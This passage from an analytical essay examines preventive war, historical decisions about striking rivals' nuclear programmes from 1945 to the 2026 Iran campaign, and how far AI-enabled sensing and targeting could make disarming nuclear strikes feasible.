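A rival may also hold back because it is uncertain. Patell and Guest suggest it might doubt whether AI can produce a decisive strategic advantage (a lead large enough to impose one's will even on nuclear-armed rivals), whether the United States is on course to get one, and whether the United States would use it to threaten other countries' survival. If a rival gave each of these a 50 percent chance and treated them as independent, it would put the chance of all three at 12.5 percent, too low to justify an attack in any of the examples above.

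### Why most shifts in power do not end in war

States rise and fall all the time, and large shifts in power do not always lead to war. The dissertation *Essays on Power Shifts, Information Uncertainty and International Conflict* starts from this fact, which is a problem for the theory. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war between rational states but not sufficient. Fearon himself thought that fear of Russia's growth made Berlin much more willing to risk war in 1914, but he found it hard to argue that this fear alone had caused the war.

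A rising state can help keep the peace by slowing its own rise. In the example where Belmor's chance of winning drops at once from 50 to 30 percent, Belmor attacks, and the war is worth 3 to Arva. If Arva instead spreads the drop over four periods and gives Belmor enough to prevent an attack, Arva keeps 7. Fearon interpreted the European custom of "compensation" this way. States that gained territory sometimes let their rivals gain some too, which reduced the rivals' reason to attack them.

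But Arva might secretly break a promise to slow down, too. The bargain works best if Belmor can monitor Arva's pace and still has time to respond when Arva speeds up. A one-off agreement to delay the whole drop by a few periods would not solve the problem, because Belmor would face the same sudden loss when the delay ended.

War is also easier to avoid if the sources of power can change hands in small amounts. Powell reports Fearon's finding that states bargaining over territory that adds to military strength never fight as long as each small transfer changes the balance only slightly. This holds even though each concession invites another demand, which might seem to give the weaker state a reason to fight rather than make the first one. War requires a sudden jump in the balance, such as from the loss of a mountain pass, and Powell found that the jump must be large if war destroys a fixed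 share of the prize. When war destroys a fifth of it, only a jump of at least 25 percentage points makes fighting certain. Arva could share computing power in small amounts, but giving Belmor a copy of a finished AI system might change the balance all at once.

Uncertainty about future power is another reason why shifts may lead to war less often than the basic models imply. *Peaceful Uncertainty* analyses states that have to estimate future shifts from past and present capabilities, and finds that models predict too much war when they assume the shift is known. A small change to the worked example shows how this could happen. Belmor would attack if it were certain that its chance of winning would fall by 10 points. If it instead saw a 70 percent chance of that fall and a 30 percent chance of no change, its expected loss would be 7 points and it would wait.

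This result is compatible with Debs and Monteiro's argument that uncertainty can cause war, because it concerns a different kind of uncertainty. Belmor may be unsure how much a programme it can see will matter, which makes waiting more attractive. Or it may be unsure whether Arva is hiding a programme that would matter a great deal, in which case a lack of evidence will not reassure it. A rival watching an AI race is likely to have both doubts. Publishing the size of a computing centre would do little to settle either if the rival's main worry were a secret military use.

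Powell also described pressures towards war that can arise even when neither state is gaining on the other. A government may fight because it expects victory to keep it in office, even though a settlement would leave the country better off. It may also decide that deterring a rival for ever would cost more than trying to remove the threat. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that if the burden of deterring the Soviet Union continued indefinitely, the United States might have to consider starting a war at the most favourable moment.

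## What states did when a rival was about to gain a decisive weapon

The spread of nuclear weapons is the closest historical test of the preventive motive. Several governments have watched a rival approach its first bomb while there was still time to attack. Some planned an attack but didn't carry it out, while others did attack.

### The American monopoly

From 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949, only the United States had nuclear weapons, and its leaders knew their monopoly would not last. *A "Wasting Asset"* (Trachtenberg, 1988) showed that preventive war had far more support in and around the American government than historians had assumed.

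Some of the best-known advocates of confronting the Soviet Union before it had the bomb were British. *Historical Trends on Preemption* describes the reasoning of the philosopher Bertrand Russell and of Winston Churchill, who was then out of office. Both wanted the West to force a settlement on the Soviets and to accept the risk of war if they refused.

In August 1950, when the US had lost its atomic monopoly but the Soviet arsenal was still tiny, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews said in a public speech that Americans should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace. The State Department quickly disowned the speech. Days later the Air Force suspended General Orvil Anderson, the head of its war college, who had told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week if ordered to. Most supporters of attacking first were less blunt, and Gentile notes that they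 often wrote cryptically because the idea went against an American ideal.

Moral aversion was one reason the idea of preventive war failed. Another was the diplomat George Kennan's view that patient containment would eventually soften Soviet power, making war unnecessary. The United States also lacked the means. It had only about fifty bombs in mid-1948, and in May 1949 a military committee reported that an atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. Meanwhile, the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe. NSC 68, the government's 1950 strategy review, rejected preventive war because many Americans would find it repugnant and because it probably would not make Moscow surrender.

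Trachtenberg argued that the real window of opportunity opened later, around 1952, when rearmament after the outbreak of the Korean War had given the United States a large arsenal and the Soviet Union still had few ways to hit American cities. Eisenhower wrote his letter about choosing the most favourable moment for war during this period, in 1953. In 1954 a study group working for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, suggested that the United States consider deliberately bringing on a war before the Soviet hydrogen bomb became a serious threat. General Matthew Ridgway, the army's chief of staff, objected that this went against the country's founding principles. By the end of 1954, official policy ruled out preventive war.

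The United States did not use its temporary lead in nuclear weapons to attack the Soviet Union. But its restraint in the 1940s is weak evidence of what a government would do if it thought it could win quickly, because American planners did not expect a quick victory. The years from 1952 to 1954 are better evidence of restraint. Trachtenberg found that even then, the closing window of American advantage made leaders more willing to risk escalation in Asia, as Van Evera's account of windows would predict.

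### Plans to attack China's programme

China began its nuclear programme in 1955. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified documents to reconstruct how the United States considered stopping it. President Kennedy was the most important supporter of action. In January 1963 his national security assistant, McGeorge Bundy, told the head of the CIA that Kennedy considered a nuclear China intolerable and wanted to be ready to act. Decades later Bundy claimed that this had been only talk, and historians still disagree about what Kennedy meant by "action". However, officials drew up plans.

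In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs listed possible measures against China, ranging from propaganda to blockade, sabotage, air attack and a tactical nuclear strike. General Curtis LeMay, their acting chairman, called overt force unrealistic. Even if force made China sign a nuclear test ban treaty, nothing would guarantee its compliance. The Chiefs also warned that China might retaliate, but thought that Soviet cooperation could make the difference between escalation and China quickly giving in.

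Kennedy therefore sought Soviet help. In July he told his envoy, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Khrushchev was not interested. He told Harriman that China would become more restrained once it had nuclear weapons, since those without them shouted the loudest. Burr and Richelson suspect that he also could not risk plotting with the United States against another communist state.

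The next potential partner was Taiwan, where the Chinese Nationalists had set up their government after losing the civil war. In September Chiang Ching-kuo, their leader's son, proposed landing commandos near the nuclear plants. Kennedy asked whether 300 to 500 men could fly to Baotou without being shot down, and said he wanted to avoid another Bay of Pigs, the failed invasion of Cuba in 1961. The two governments still agreed to study the idea. In December the Joint Chiefs finished a plan for conventional bombing, but it needed so many flights that they proposed studying a nuclear attack as well.

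Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, made the most careful case against an attack. In a study of October 1963, he concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of military power in Asia. American forces could hit China, and the United States was out of China's reach, so he expected Chinese leaders to keep the bomb to deter attacks on their own territory. In terms of the bargaining model, Johnson expected a small shift in power, not the large one Kennedy expected.

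Johnson examined the attack itself in April 1964. He thought success would remove one reason for India and perhaps Japan to build their own bombs. But American intelligence might not have found all the important sites, and an attack would probably delay China's programme by only four or five years. China would then rebuild, most likely underground and behind stronger air defences. It might also retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. Johnson considered a secret raid the most politically feasible option, but preferred to hold it back unless China committed open aggression.

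He was right to worry about the intelligence. CIA analysts assumed that China's first bomb would use plutonium, and mistook the plant at Baotou for a plutonium reactor. China was enriching uranium at Lanzhou, in a plant that Johnson, relying on CIA reports, described as incomplete and perhaps impossible to complete. Lanzhou had produced its first weapons-grade uranium by mid-January 1964, so destroying Baotou alone would have left the source of the bomb material intact. In August the CIA predicted that China would not test a bomb before the end of the year, but China tested one on 16 October.

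President Lyndon Johnson had already approved his advisers' recommendation, on 15 September, to let the test happen rather than launch an unprovoked attack alone. If fighting with China broke out for another reason, they would reconsider. Bundy sounded out the Soviet ambassador ten days later and got another refusal. Burr and Richelson attribute Johnson's decision mainly to his wish to avoid a war with China, which they think the coming election probably reinforced. After the test, Washington kept refusing Nationalist leaders' requests for an attack. China did not go on to attack its neighbours in the way Kennedy had feared, and Burr and Richelson conclude that bombing its plants would have done far more harm than good.

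### Soviet threats in 1969

Five years later, the Soviet Union seemed to be considering the attack it had refused to discuss. On 2 March 1969, Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on Zhenbao, a disputed island in the Ussuri River. Gerson (2010) argues in *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* that China's leader, Mao Zedong, meant to deter Soviet aggression by showing that China would fight. Soviet leaders saw the ambush as aggression, and they both offered talks and repeatedly hinted at a nuclear strike, especially on China's nuclear facilities.

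According to a declassified record published by Burr (2001), Boris Davydov, a KGB officer working as a diplomat, asked a State Department official in August 1969 how Washington would react if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear facilities. The State Department called the question a curiosity and put the chance of an attack at less than fifty-fifty. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security assistant, wrote that the Soviets "would not ask such questions lightly".

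It is still unclear who in Moscow wanted an attack. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who later defected, wrote in a controversial memoir that Defence Minister Andrei Grechko favoured a massive nuclear strike and that other officers opposed it. American specialists thought a limited strike was unlikely because it could not permanently remove the Chinese military threat. France's foreign minister believed the Soviets only wanted to frighten China into negotiating.

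If so, the threats worked, though they frightened China more than Moscow probably intended. Chinese leaders had dismissed the public threats in March, but took them seriously after 27 August, when the head of the CIA told reporters that Moscow had been asking foreign governments how they would react to a strike. China agreed to talks, but its leaders then began to suspect, on little evidence, that the talks were cover for a surprise attack. By mid-October they had left Beijing, and on 18 October they put their nuclear forces on full alert. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Sino Soviet Border Dispute Fact Sheet* (2023) describes this as the only time China has done so.

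China already had nuclear weapons in 1969, so this case comes closest to a preventive attack on a nuclear-armed state. But its arsenal was rudimentary, and Gerson finds that China's leaders had little confidence in it. They relied more on their enormous army and the prospect of a long war. Premier Zhou Enlai reportedly said that China would answer an attack with a war that knew no boundaries. If the Soviet Union ever meant to attack, Chinese manpower may therefore have deterred it more than Chinese warheads did.

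### Reactors bombed in Iraq and Syria

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said that Iraq would use it to make atomic bombs and that Israel could not let an enemy sworn to its destruction have them. He wanted to strike before the reactor started running, because bombing it afterwards could spread radioactive material. American planners had faced the same problem in 1963, when they tried to find out from the air whether the supposed reactor at Baotou was hot. The heads of Israel's foreign and military intelligence services opposed the Osirak raid, as did the opposition leader, Shimon Peres.

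The attack killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer. The UN Security Council condemned it unanimously, and the United States briefly held back deliveries of fighter aircraft to Israel. Iraq, which was at war with Iran, did not retaliate.

Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor used to be the standard example of a successful preventive strike. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer challenged that view in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), using Iraqi sources and interviews with scientists from the nuclear programme. She found that before the raid Iraq had been drifting towards a weapons option without a firm plan or full political backing. The reactor was poorly suited to making bomb material under French and international supervision. After the raid, Saddam Hussein ordered a secret weapons programme with much more money and staff.

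The raid closed off the plutonium route, so the new programme had to enrich uranium, which was slower and harder. But the raid also moved the work out of inspectors' sight. A decade later, despite much waste, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. The 1991 Gulf War and the inspections after it ended the programme. Nobody can know whether Iraq would have built a bomb sooner if Israel had left Osirak alone, and defenders of the raid can fairly say that Saddam might have started a weapons programme anyway. But the raid does not show that bombing a reactor can end a government's interest in nuclear weapons.

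In 2007 Israel discovered that Syria was secretly building a nuclear reactor at al-Kibar, in the eastern desert, with North Korean help. Prime Minister Ehud Olmert asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. Vice President Dick Cheney supported the request, but the secretaries of state and defence opposed it. Bush refused because American intelligence had found a reactor but could not confirm that Syria had a programme to turn its plutonium into weapons. Israel destroyed the reactor on 6 September, and Syria's nuclear programme seems to have ended with it.

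Israel did not officially admit its attack on Syria's reactor until 2018. Its silence let President Bashar al-Assad pretend that little had happened, and he did not retaliate. Syria levelled the site, and no evidence has emerged that it built another reactor. Syria depended on foreign help for a project centred on one building, while Iraq had thousands of its own technicians and a government that wanted to start again.

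### The attacks on Iran

For more than a decade, Israeli leaders argued over whether to bomb Iran's nuclear programme. Around 2010, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and Defence Minister Ehud Barak wanted to prepare an attack, but the heads of the army and of Mossad, the foreign intelligence service, resisted. By then Iran could enrich uranium at more than one plant, including one deep inside a mountain at Fordow.

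Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025. Netanyahu said that Iran could build a bomb within months or a year if nobody stopped it. In March, American intelligence agencies had told Congress that Iran was not building one. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, later calculated that Iran had about 441 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent when the attack began. That is close to weapons grade, and would be enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. Few people doubted that Iran could make bomb material quickly, so the disagreement was mostly about what it intended to do.

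The United States joined the war on 22 June, dropping twelve of its heaviest penetrating bombs on Fordow and two on the enrichment plant at Natanz, and firing cruise missiles at the nuclear complex at Isfahan. Iran launched more than 500 ballistic missiles at Israel during the war, killing about 30 people. Iranian officials put Iran's dead at over 1,000. Iran responded much more mildly to the United States, firing at an American air base in Qatar after giving warning and killing nobody. A ceasefire followed on 24 June.

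President Trump said the strikes had obliterated the programme. A leaked early assessment by the Pentagon's intelligence agency estimated that they had delayed it by months, and in July a Pentagon spokesman put the delay at one to two years. These estimates mostly concern how fast Iran could restore its plants, and they do not establish what happened to the uranium. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, and inspectors could no longer verify where the stockpile was. In September 2025 the *Washington Post* reported, based on satellite images, that Iran had stepped up construction at another deep site, Pickaxe Mountain near Natanz.

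The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, with much broader aims. They killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and bombed missile forces, the navy and government targets as well as nuclear sites. American forces used AI tools to help select targets. Trump said he was removing imminent threats, including Iran's nuclear ambitions and its missiles, and called on Iranians to take over their government. Secretary of State Marco Rubio gave a reason closer to preemption. He said that Israel was going to attack, that Iran would then have hit American forces, and that striking first would reduce American casualties. Trump disputed the suggestion that Israel had forced him to attack.

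The evidence that Iran's nuclear program posed an urgent threat was weak. In written testimony that March, Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, said Iran had made no effort to rebuild its enrichment capacity since the previous June. Iran retaliated far more heavily than in 2025. It fired missiles and drones at Israel and at Gulf states that hosted American bases, killed American soldiers in Kuwait, and stopped most shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. The two sides agreed to a ceasefire in April.

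The two campaigns clearly set back Iran's ability to enrich uranium, but it is much less certain that they made a bomb less likely in the long run. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said in March 2026 that almost half of Iran's uranium enriched to 60 percent was probably still in tunnels at Isfahan. Iran's surviving leaders have the material, much of the knowledge and a stronger reason to want a deterrent. They also know that Israeli intelligence had penetrated the programme deeply enough to find and kill many of its scientists, which could make rushing to build a bomb in secret look very dangerous. Iraq's example suggests that the decisive evidence may take years to appear.

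### Which rivals get attacked

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps collected every case they could find, from 1941 to 2000, in which a state attacked or seriously considered attacking the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons. They compared these with pairs of states in which no attack was considered. A state was more likely to attack, or seriously consider it, if the two states had fought each other before, if their foreign-policy interests were far apart, or if the state seeking the bomb was highly autocratic.

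These results fit the commitment problem, but the study counts attacks that governments seriously considered together with those they carried out, so it explains what alarms governments better than what makes them go to war. Its sample also leaves out targets that already had nuclear weapons, so it cannot show how well those weapons protect a state.

When Israel or the United States bombed Iraq, Syria and Iran, none of the three had nuclear weapons or an ally willing to use them on its behalf. China had no nuclear weapons in 1963 and 1964, but an attack could have started a large conventional war. The United States faced a similar danger in 1994, when it considered bombing North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon, because North Korean artillery was within range of Seoul. The Soviet Union from 1949 and China in 1969 had small nuclear arsenals, and no state launched a preventive attack on either arsenal.

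| Target | Could it retaliate with nuclear weapons? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1945–49 | No | No attack |
| Soviet Union, 1949–54 | Yes, mainly against American allies | No attack |
| China, 1963–64 | No | Plans, no attack |
| China, 1969 | Barely | Threats, no attack |
| Iraq, 1981 | No | Attack |
| Syria, 2007 | No | Attack |
| Iran, 2025 and 2026 | No | Attack |

This pattern supports the view that even a modest chance of nuclear retaliation discourages preventive attacks, but it rests on few cases. The states that escaped attack also had large armies or could threaten an attacker's allies. And a government expecting to lose its independence might accept risks that the United States refused in 1954 and 1964, when its survival was not immediately threatened.

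### How far the cases apply to AI

The United States, China and Russia can all retaliate with nuclear weapons, so if one of them bombed another's computing centres, it would face a far more dangerous opponent than Iraq, Syria or Iran. The successful raids on reactors are therefore poor evidence that a great power would bomb a rival's AI programme. They are more relevant to a state that hosts large computing centres but has no nuclear weapons or dependable nuclear ally.

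The physical targets differ too. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which takes years and specialised plants to make. Computing centres, like those plants, are large and hard to hide, but a trained AI system is a set of files that its owner can copy to another site before an attack. Bombing the centre would slow further training but might not destroy the finished system. A nuclear programme also has recognisable thresholds, such as the loading of reactor fuel or a first test, while AI development has no equally clear point at which an attacker would know time was running out.

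The intelligence problem does apply to AI, and may be worse. American analysts in 1964 knew roughly how to make a bomb, yet still watched the wrong plant. A government watching a rival's largest computing centre could likewise miss an important software advance made elsewhere. Bombing may also lead the target to hide its work. After the Osirak strike, Iraq switched to a different technology that it could pursue in secret, and a state whose computing centres were attacked could spread its machines over many smaller sites, though they would run somewhat less efficiently.

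Robert Johnson thought that delaying China's bomb by four or five years was not worth the risks of an attack, because China would get the bomb in the end and the United States could live with it. In an AI race, a government might believe that delaying its rival by even six months would let it overtake that rival and stay ahead. It would then be much more tempted than the United States was in 1964 to launch a strike with only temporary effects.

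## Using AI to find and destroy nuclear forces

The air strikes on reactors and enrichment plants in Iraq, Syria and Iran hit buildings at known locations. An attacker trying to disarm a nuclear power would have to destroy finished weapons, many of them mobile or hidden, and do it almost at once, because the victim could fire any that survived. Arva's lorry-tracking system made such an attack look possible. Whether real AI could do the same depends on the kind of weapon and the stage of the attack.

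### The steps of a disarming strike

To destroy a missile on a lorry, an attacker has to complete five steps:

- *Detect*: a satellite, drone or other sensor picks up something that might be the launcher.
- *Identify*: analysts or software distinguish it from a fuel tanker, a decoy or an empty launcher.
- *Track*: the attacker keeps up with its position until a weapon arrives.
- *Hit*: the weapon works, gets there and explodes close enough.
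- *Confirm*: the attacker finds out whether the launcher is gone, so that it can fire again if necessary.

AI can help most with identifying and tracking targets. Software can search far more pictures and radio signals than human analysts can, and combine them faster. It can also help detect targets by picking weak signals out of noise, but only if a sensor recorded them. Hitting the target depends mainly on the weapon's speed, accuracy and explosive power. Confirming that the target was destroyed requires observing it again, perhaps through the dust of a nuclear explosion.

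The chances of success at each step multiply together, as they do for Wohlstetter's hurdles for a retaliatory force. If detection, tracking and hitting each succeed 90 percent of the time, the attacker destroys only 73 percent of its targets, even with software that never misidentifies anything.

### Silos

Missile silos are hard to destroy but easy to find, because they don't move and satellites can photograph them. AI therefore adds little to the first three steps, though it might help judge which silos hold missiles if a country has built more silos than it fills. Whether an attack destroys the silos depends mostly on how close the warheads land.

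Missiles have become much more accurate. In *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, the political scientist Daryl Press estimates that two warheads from an American Minuteman III missile had about a 79 percent chance of destroying a Russian silo in 1985 and would have about a 96 percent chance today. The missile's median miss distance fell from 183 metres to about 120. Submarine-launched missiles improved even more. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a Belfer Center policy brief by Press and Keir Lieber, puts the chance that one such warhead would destroy a silo at about 9 percent in 1985 and 90 percent now.

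A bomb's destructive radius grows only with the cube root of its explosive power, so halving the miss distance lets a bomb one-eighth as powerful destroy the same target. Press adds that accurate warheads can destroy some silos by exploding in the air, which produces little fallout, and that attackers can now aim three or more warheads at one silo. In the past, the first explosions might have destroyed the warheads arriving behind them.

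Better gyroscopes, fuzes and navigation produced most of these gains, and AI had little to do with them. The percentages come from models, since nobody has attacked a field of silos. Even if the models are right, firing two warheads at each of 200 silos would leave eight missiles on average. If a pair of warheads has a 96 percent chance of destroying a silo, and their failures are independent, each warhead has an 80 percent chance. Three warheads per silo would then leave an average of 1.6 missiles, and four would leave about 0.3. But four per silo would require 800 warheads, and the missiles would still have to be in their silos when the warheads arrived.

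### Missiles on lorries

Russia, China and North Korea all put some of their missiles on mobile launchers. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) describes how AI could threaten them. Drones could watch continuously, and algorithms could combine data from many sources to follow launchers in nearly real time. But the paper points out that the attacker would still have to send each launcher's position to its missiles or aircraft and get a weapon there before the launcher moved.

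The number of warheads needed to destroy a mobile launcher depends heavily on the delay between the last sighting and the strike. For a rough calculation, suppose the launcher drives off at 40 kilometres an hour just after it is last seen. Half an hour later, roughly the flight time of an intercontinental missile, it could be anywhere within 20 kilometres, an area of about 1,250 square kilometres. If one warhead destroys any launcher within 3 kilometres, the attacker needs at least 45 warheads to cover that area. If the delay is five minutes, the area shrinks to about 35 square kilometres, only slightly more than one warhead covers. A launcher that must stay on roads has fewer places to go, but it may be able to hide in tunnels or under bridges.

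AI can shorten the time analysts and commanders take, but not a missile's flight time. In principle, an attacker could correct the missile's aim on the way, but Press explains that the United States generally avoids making its nuclear weapons depend on outside signals because an enemy could jam them or use the radio link to corrupt the weapon. A drone already overhead could strike within minutes, but the attacker would need drones within reach of every launcher at the same moment, inside defended airspace, without revealing the planned attack.

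### Submarines and transparent oceans

Seawater blocks light and most radio waves within a short distance, so navies hunt submarines mainly by sound. This sometimes worked well long before modern AI. According to the Belfer Center brief, the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea during parts of the Cold War. A submarine's safety therefore depends on how quiet it is and how well its crew handles it.

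Some strategists now worry about "transparent oceans", in which cheap sensors, underwater drones and AI would let a navy follow even quiet submarines. Two former American arms-control officials, Pranay Vaddi and Chris McGuire, discussed this in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*. Software could pick out a faint engine noise from the sounds of ships and waves, or work out where to search next. Horowitz describes an American naval research programme, Task Force Ocean, that aimed to collect ocean data and train software to track better than people can. Sensors in narrow waters, such as the gaps between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, could also detect passing submarines.

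Watching a whole patrol area is much harder. Suppose one sensor can detect a quiet submarine 10 kilometres away. Covering 5 million square kilometres of ocean would then take about 16,000 sensors, even if their ranges never overlapped. If better software doubled the range, the number would fall to about 4,000. AI could therefore make a large difference, but the navy would still need thousands of sensors that stayed quiet, ran for months on little power and sent back data, which is difficult because underwater communication is slow and short-ranged.

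Horowitz thinks these limits will make it hard to track missile submarines in real time. Even British and Chinese submarines, which have to pass through known chokepoints, would take so many sensors to monitor that it would require advances in batteries and miniature electronics as well as in AI. Detecting a submarine as it enters the open ocean would also not be enough to locate it a week later.

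Press is more worried. He mentions quantum sensors, which use the behaviour of individual particles to measure very small physical changes and might detect submarines in new ways. In 2023 he wrote that even sceptics expected fairly mature versions in roughly a decade. But in *New Era or New Error?* (2019), an exchange of letters, Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas argued that Press and Lieber had given no valid technical basis for applying their claims to the American submarine force.

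The threat to submarines may differ from country to country. A navy with quiet submarines and open water close to its ports has much less to fear than one with noisy submarines and only a few ways out to sea. If submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, they could still hide elsewhere. Fearon passes on a suggestion that the United States, Russia and China could move missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where no enemy navy could follow.

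### Bombers

Bombers on the ground are large, fragile and usually parked at known airfields. AI could count them in satellite pictures and notice when crews start loading fuel or weapons, but an attacker who achieves surprise hardly needs AI. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia and used them to hit bombers, including types that can carry nuclear weapons, at several air bases, though Russia still had its missiles and submarines.

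With a few minutes' warning, bomber crews can take off. The attacker then has to track the aircraft and shoot them down, which depends on radar, fighters and distance. A country that fears an attack can also spread its bombers over more airfields or keep some in the air. Horowitz notes that uncrewed bombers could stay up for weeks with refuelling, which might make a small force harder to catch, though the country would have less control over nuclear weapons with nobody on board. An attacker who wanted to catch the bombers on the ground and the submarines at sea would have to hit both before the attack on one alerted the crews of the other.

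### The arithmetic of 110 targets

Suppose Belmor adds ten missile submarines, all at sea, to its hundred lorries. Arva now has 110 targets to destroy. If it has the same chance of destroying each target, and each success or failure is independent of the others, the results are as follows.

| Chance of destroying each target | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
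| 95% | 5.5 | 0.4% |
| 99% | 1.1 | 33% |
| 99.9% | 0.11 | 90% |

The last column is the chance of success for one target raised to the 110th power. A success rate of 95 percent per target would be remarkable in an ordinary war, but Arva would still almost certainly fail to disarm Belmor. It needs about 99.4 percent per target for an even chance of disarming Belmor. To reach 99.9 percent per target, it would need a success rate of about 99.975 percent at each of the first four steps.

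Targets also differ in ways the average doesn't show. At 95 percent, the chance that at least one of the ten submarines survives is about 40 percent. If that submarine carried a dozen missiles with two warheads each, it could hit Arva's cities with 24 warheads, more than the twenty Arva would find unbearable, provided the crew received an order to fire and Arva's defences did not stop the missiles.

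Checking whether each shot succeeded could help Arva a great deal. If it could see every miss immediately and shoot again with the same 95 percent chance, it would destroy 99.75 percent of the targets on average and have a 76 percent chance of leaving none. But a second shot helps only if the first failed because the weapon happened to miss or malfunction. If Arva hit a decoy, it would probably confirm the hit and see no reason to shoot again. Belmor's surviving crews could also launch before the second shot arrived.

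The least safe assumption is that failures are independent, because a single cause could affect many launchers at once. Arva's software might learn to recognise the radio set that all of them carried, which could expose many of them, or Belmor might have a decoy that fooled the software every time, which could save them all.

Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that Arva's system works as intended, in which case it has a 99.9 percent chance of destroying each target. Otherwise, Belmor has found a countermeasure that cuts that chance to 50 percent for every target. On average, Arva still destroys about 95 percent of the targets. But the chance that none survives is 81 percent, compared with 0.4 percent in the table for a 95 percent success rate. There is also a 10 percent chance that around 55 targets survive, which would be practically impossible if each target's survival were independent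 of the others'.

Assuming independence can therefore make a disarming strike look much less likely to succeed than it is, and can hide the chance of a disaster. Arva's leaders would want to know whether Belmor has the countermeasure, but might not find out until the attack had begun.

### Whether hiding is getting harder

*The New Era of Counterforce* (Lieber and Press, 2017) made the best-known case that nuclear forces are becoming more vulnerable. States have traditionally protected their weapons by hardening them, hiding them and owning a lot of them. Accurate warheads make hardening less effective, and cuts in arsenals since the Cold War have left fewer weapons for an attacker to destroy. Lieber and Press argued that better sensors were now making weapons harder to hide as well.

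They compare the present with the 1991 Gulf War, when the American-led coalition had great difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles. Since then, the United States has gained better radar satellites, drones that watch one place for hours and ground sensors that can pick up the sound or vibration of a passing vehicle. Press thinks greater computing power is perhaps the most important change, because it lets analysts use the large amounts of data now available. He accepts that early AI systems were easy to fool, but expects AI to improve as it trains on more examples of submarine and launcher signatures.

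Lieber and Press thought powerful states could still deploy secure forces, but that weaker states with small arsenals would struggle to do so. Lieber also told Inside Science that North Korea would find countermeasures to whatever technology the United States developed.

Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, made the main opposing case in his book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023). *More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin, 2025) explains Geist's two reasons why more data will not let a computer see everything that matters on a battlefield. One is that the data may be wrong, because an enemy can plant false reports and sensors can break. The attacker needs a theory about the data to decide which to ignore, and if that theory is wrong, more data may not help.

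The other reason is computational. If ten identical lorries appear in one satellite picture and ten in the next, there are about 3.6 million ways to match them. Known methods can quickly find the best match between two pictures, but with three or more, no known method is sure to find it fast enough as the number of lorries grows. Geist argues that problems like this make complete awareness unattainable in the time an attacker has, however powerful its computers become.

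Lin, who admires the book, points out two limits to this argument. The mathematical result concerns the worst cases, and real battlefields may be easier. An approximate answer can also take far less computing than a perfect one, and may be good enough. Both points are fair, but they help an ordinary commander more than someone planning a disarming strike. An approximation that misplaces five launchers out of a hundred would be excellent in a conventional war, but in a disarming strike those five could survive to retaliate. Belmor can also deliberately make Arva's problem harder. But the computational difficulty Geist describes would not protect a force that drove the same roads on the same days.

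Decoys show how this contest works. If Belmor adds 300 convincing fake launchers to its 100 real ones, Arva has 400 possible targets. Software that correctly dismisses 90 percent of the fakes and wrongly dismisses 5 percent of the real launchers would cut the list to 125, but it would leave out five real launchers. Arva could set the software to dismiss fewer vehicles, which would miss fewer real launchers but keep more fakes on the list.

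Belmor also knows its own forces better than Arva does. It can run its own software against its launchers and fix whatever gives them away. Geist expects AI to be most useful to the side that is hiding. *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, a review of his book by Karadeniz (2025), singles out his idea of "fog-of-war machines", which would use AI to confuse an enemy. Crews can also choose their routes by tossing coins. Arva cannot predict the toss from past habits, however much intelligence it has, but randomness gives no protection from a drone that is already following the lorry.

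This argument predates the current generation of AI. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) describes three workshops that RAND held in 2017. At the second, a group of mostly nuclear specialists concluded that AI could let a state track and target its rival's retaliatory forces. Another group, which included a prominent expert on software that generates realistic fakes, disagreed, arguing that the rival could deceive the tracking software. AI has since become much better at both tracking and deception, so the disagreement remains.

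Fearon, in Kreps and colleagues, doubts that even AI far beyond human ability could calculate a trustworthy probability that a disarming strike would succeed. Such a strike would require thousands of uncertain steps to go right. An attacker can test its missiles on a range and practise following enemy lorries in peacetime, but it cannot test the whole operation against an enemy that may be saving its best decoys for a war. A worried state could also hide nuclear weapons in the oceans or inside the attacker's own territory, where a strike on its known forces would miss them.

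Fearon's argument is strongest for large, varied arsenals whose owners have time to adapt. It is weaker for a state with a few dozen missiles, little money for decoys and a rival that improves faster than the state can respond. The argument also concerns how much confidence an attacker should have, and a panicked leader might strike with less.

### AI targeting in the Iran campaign

The war that began in February 2026 has been the fullest public demonstration of AI in targeting so far. AI Frontiers' commentary *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) reports that American forces hit more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks and Israeli forces hit thousands more. Both countries used AI to track huge numbers of moving objects, including their own forces, and to assign targets. Iran also used AI to track tankers and American helicopters.

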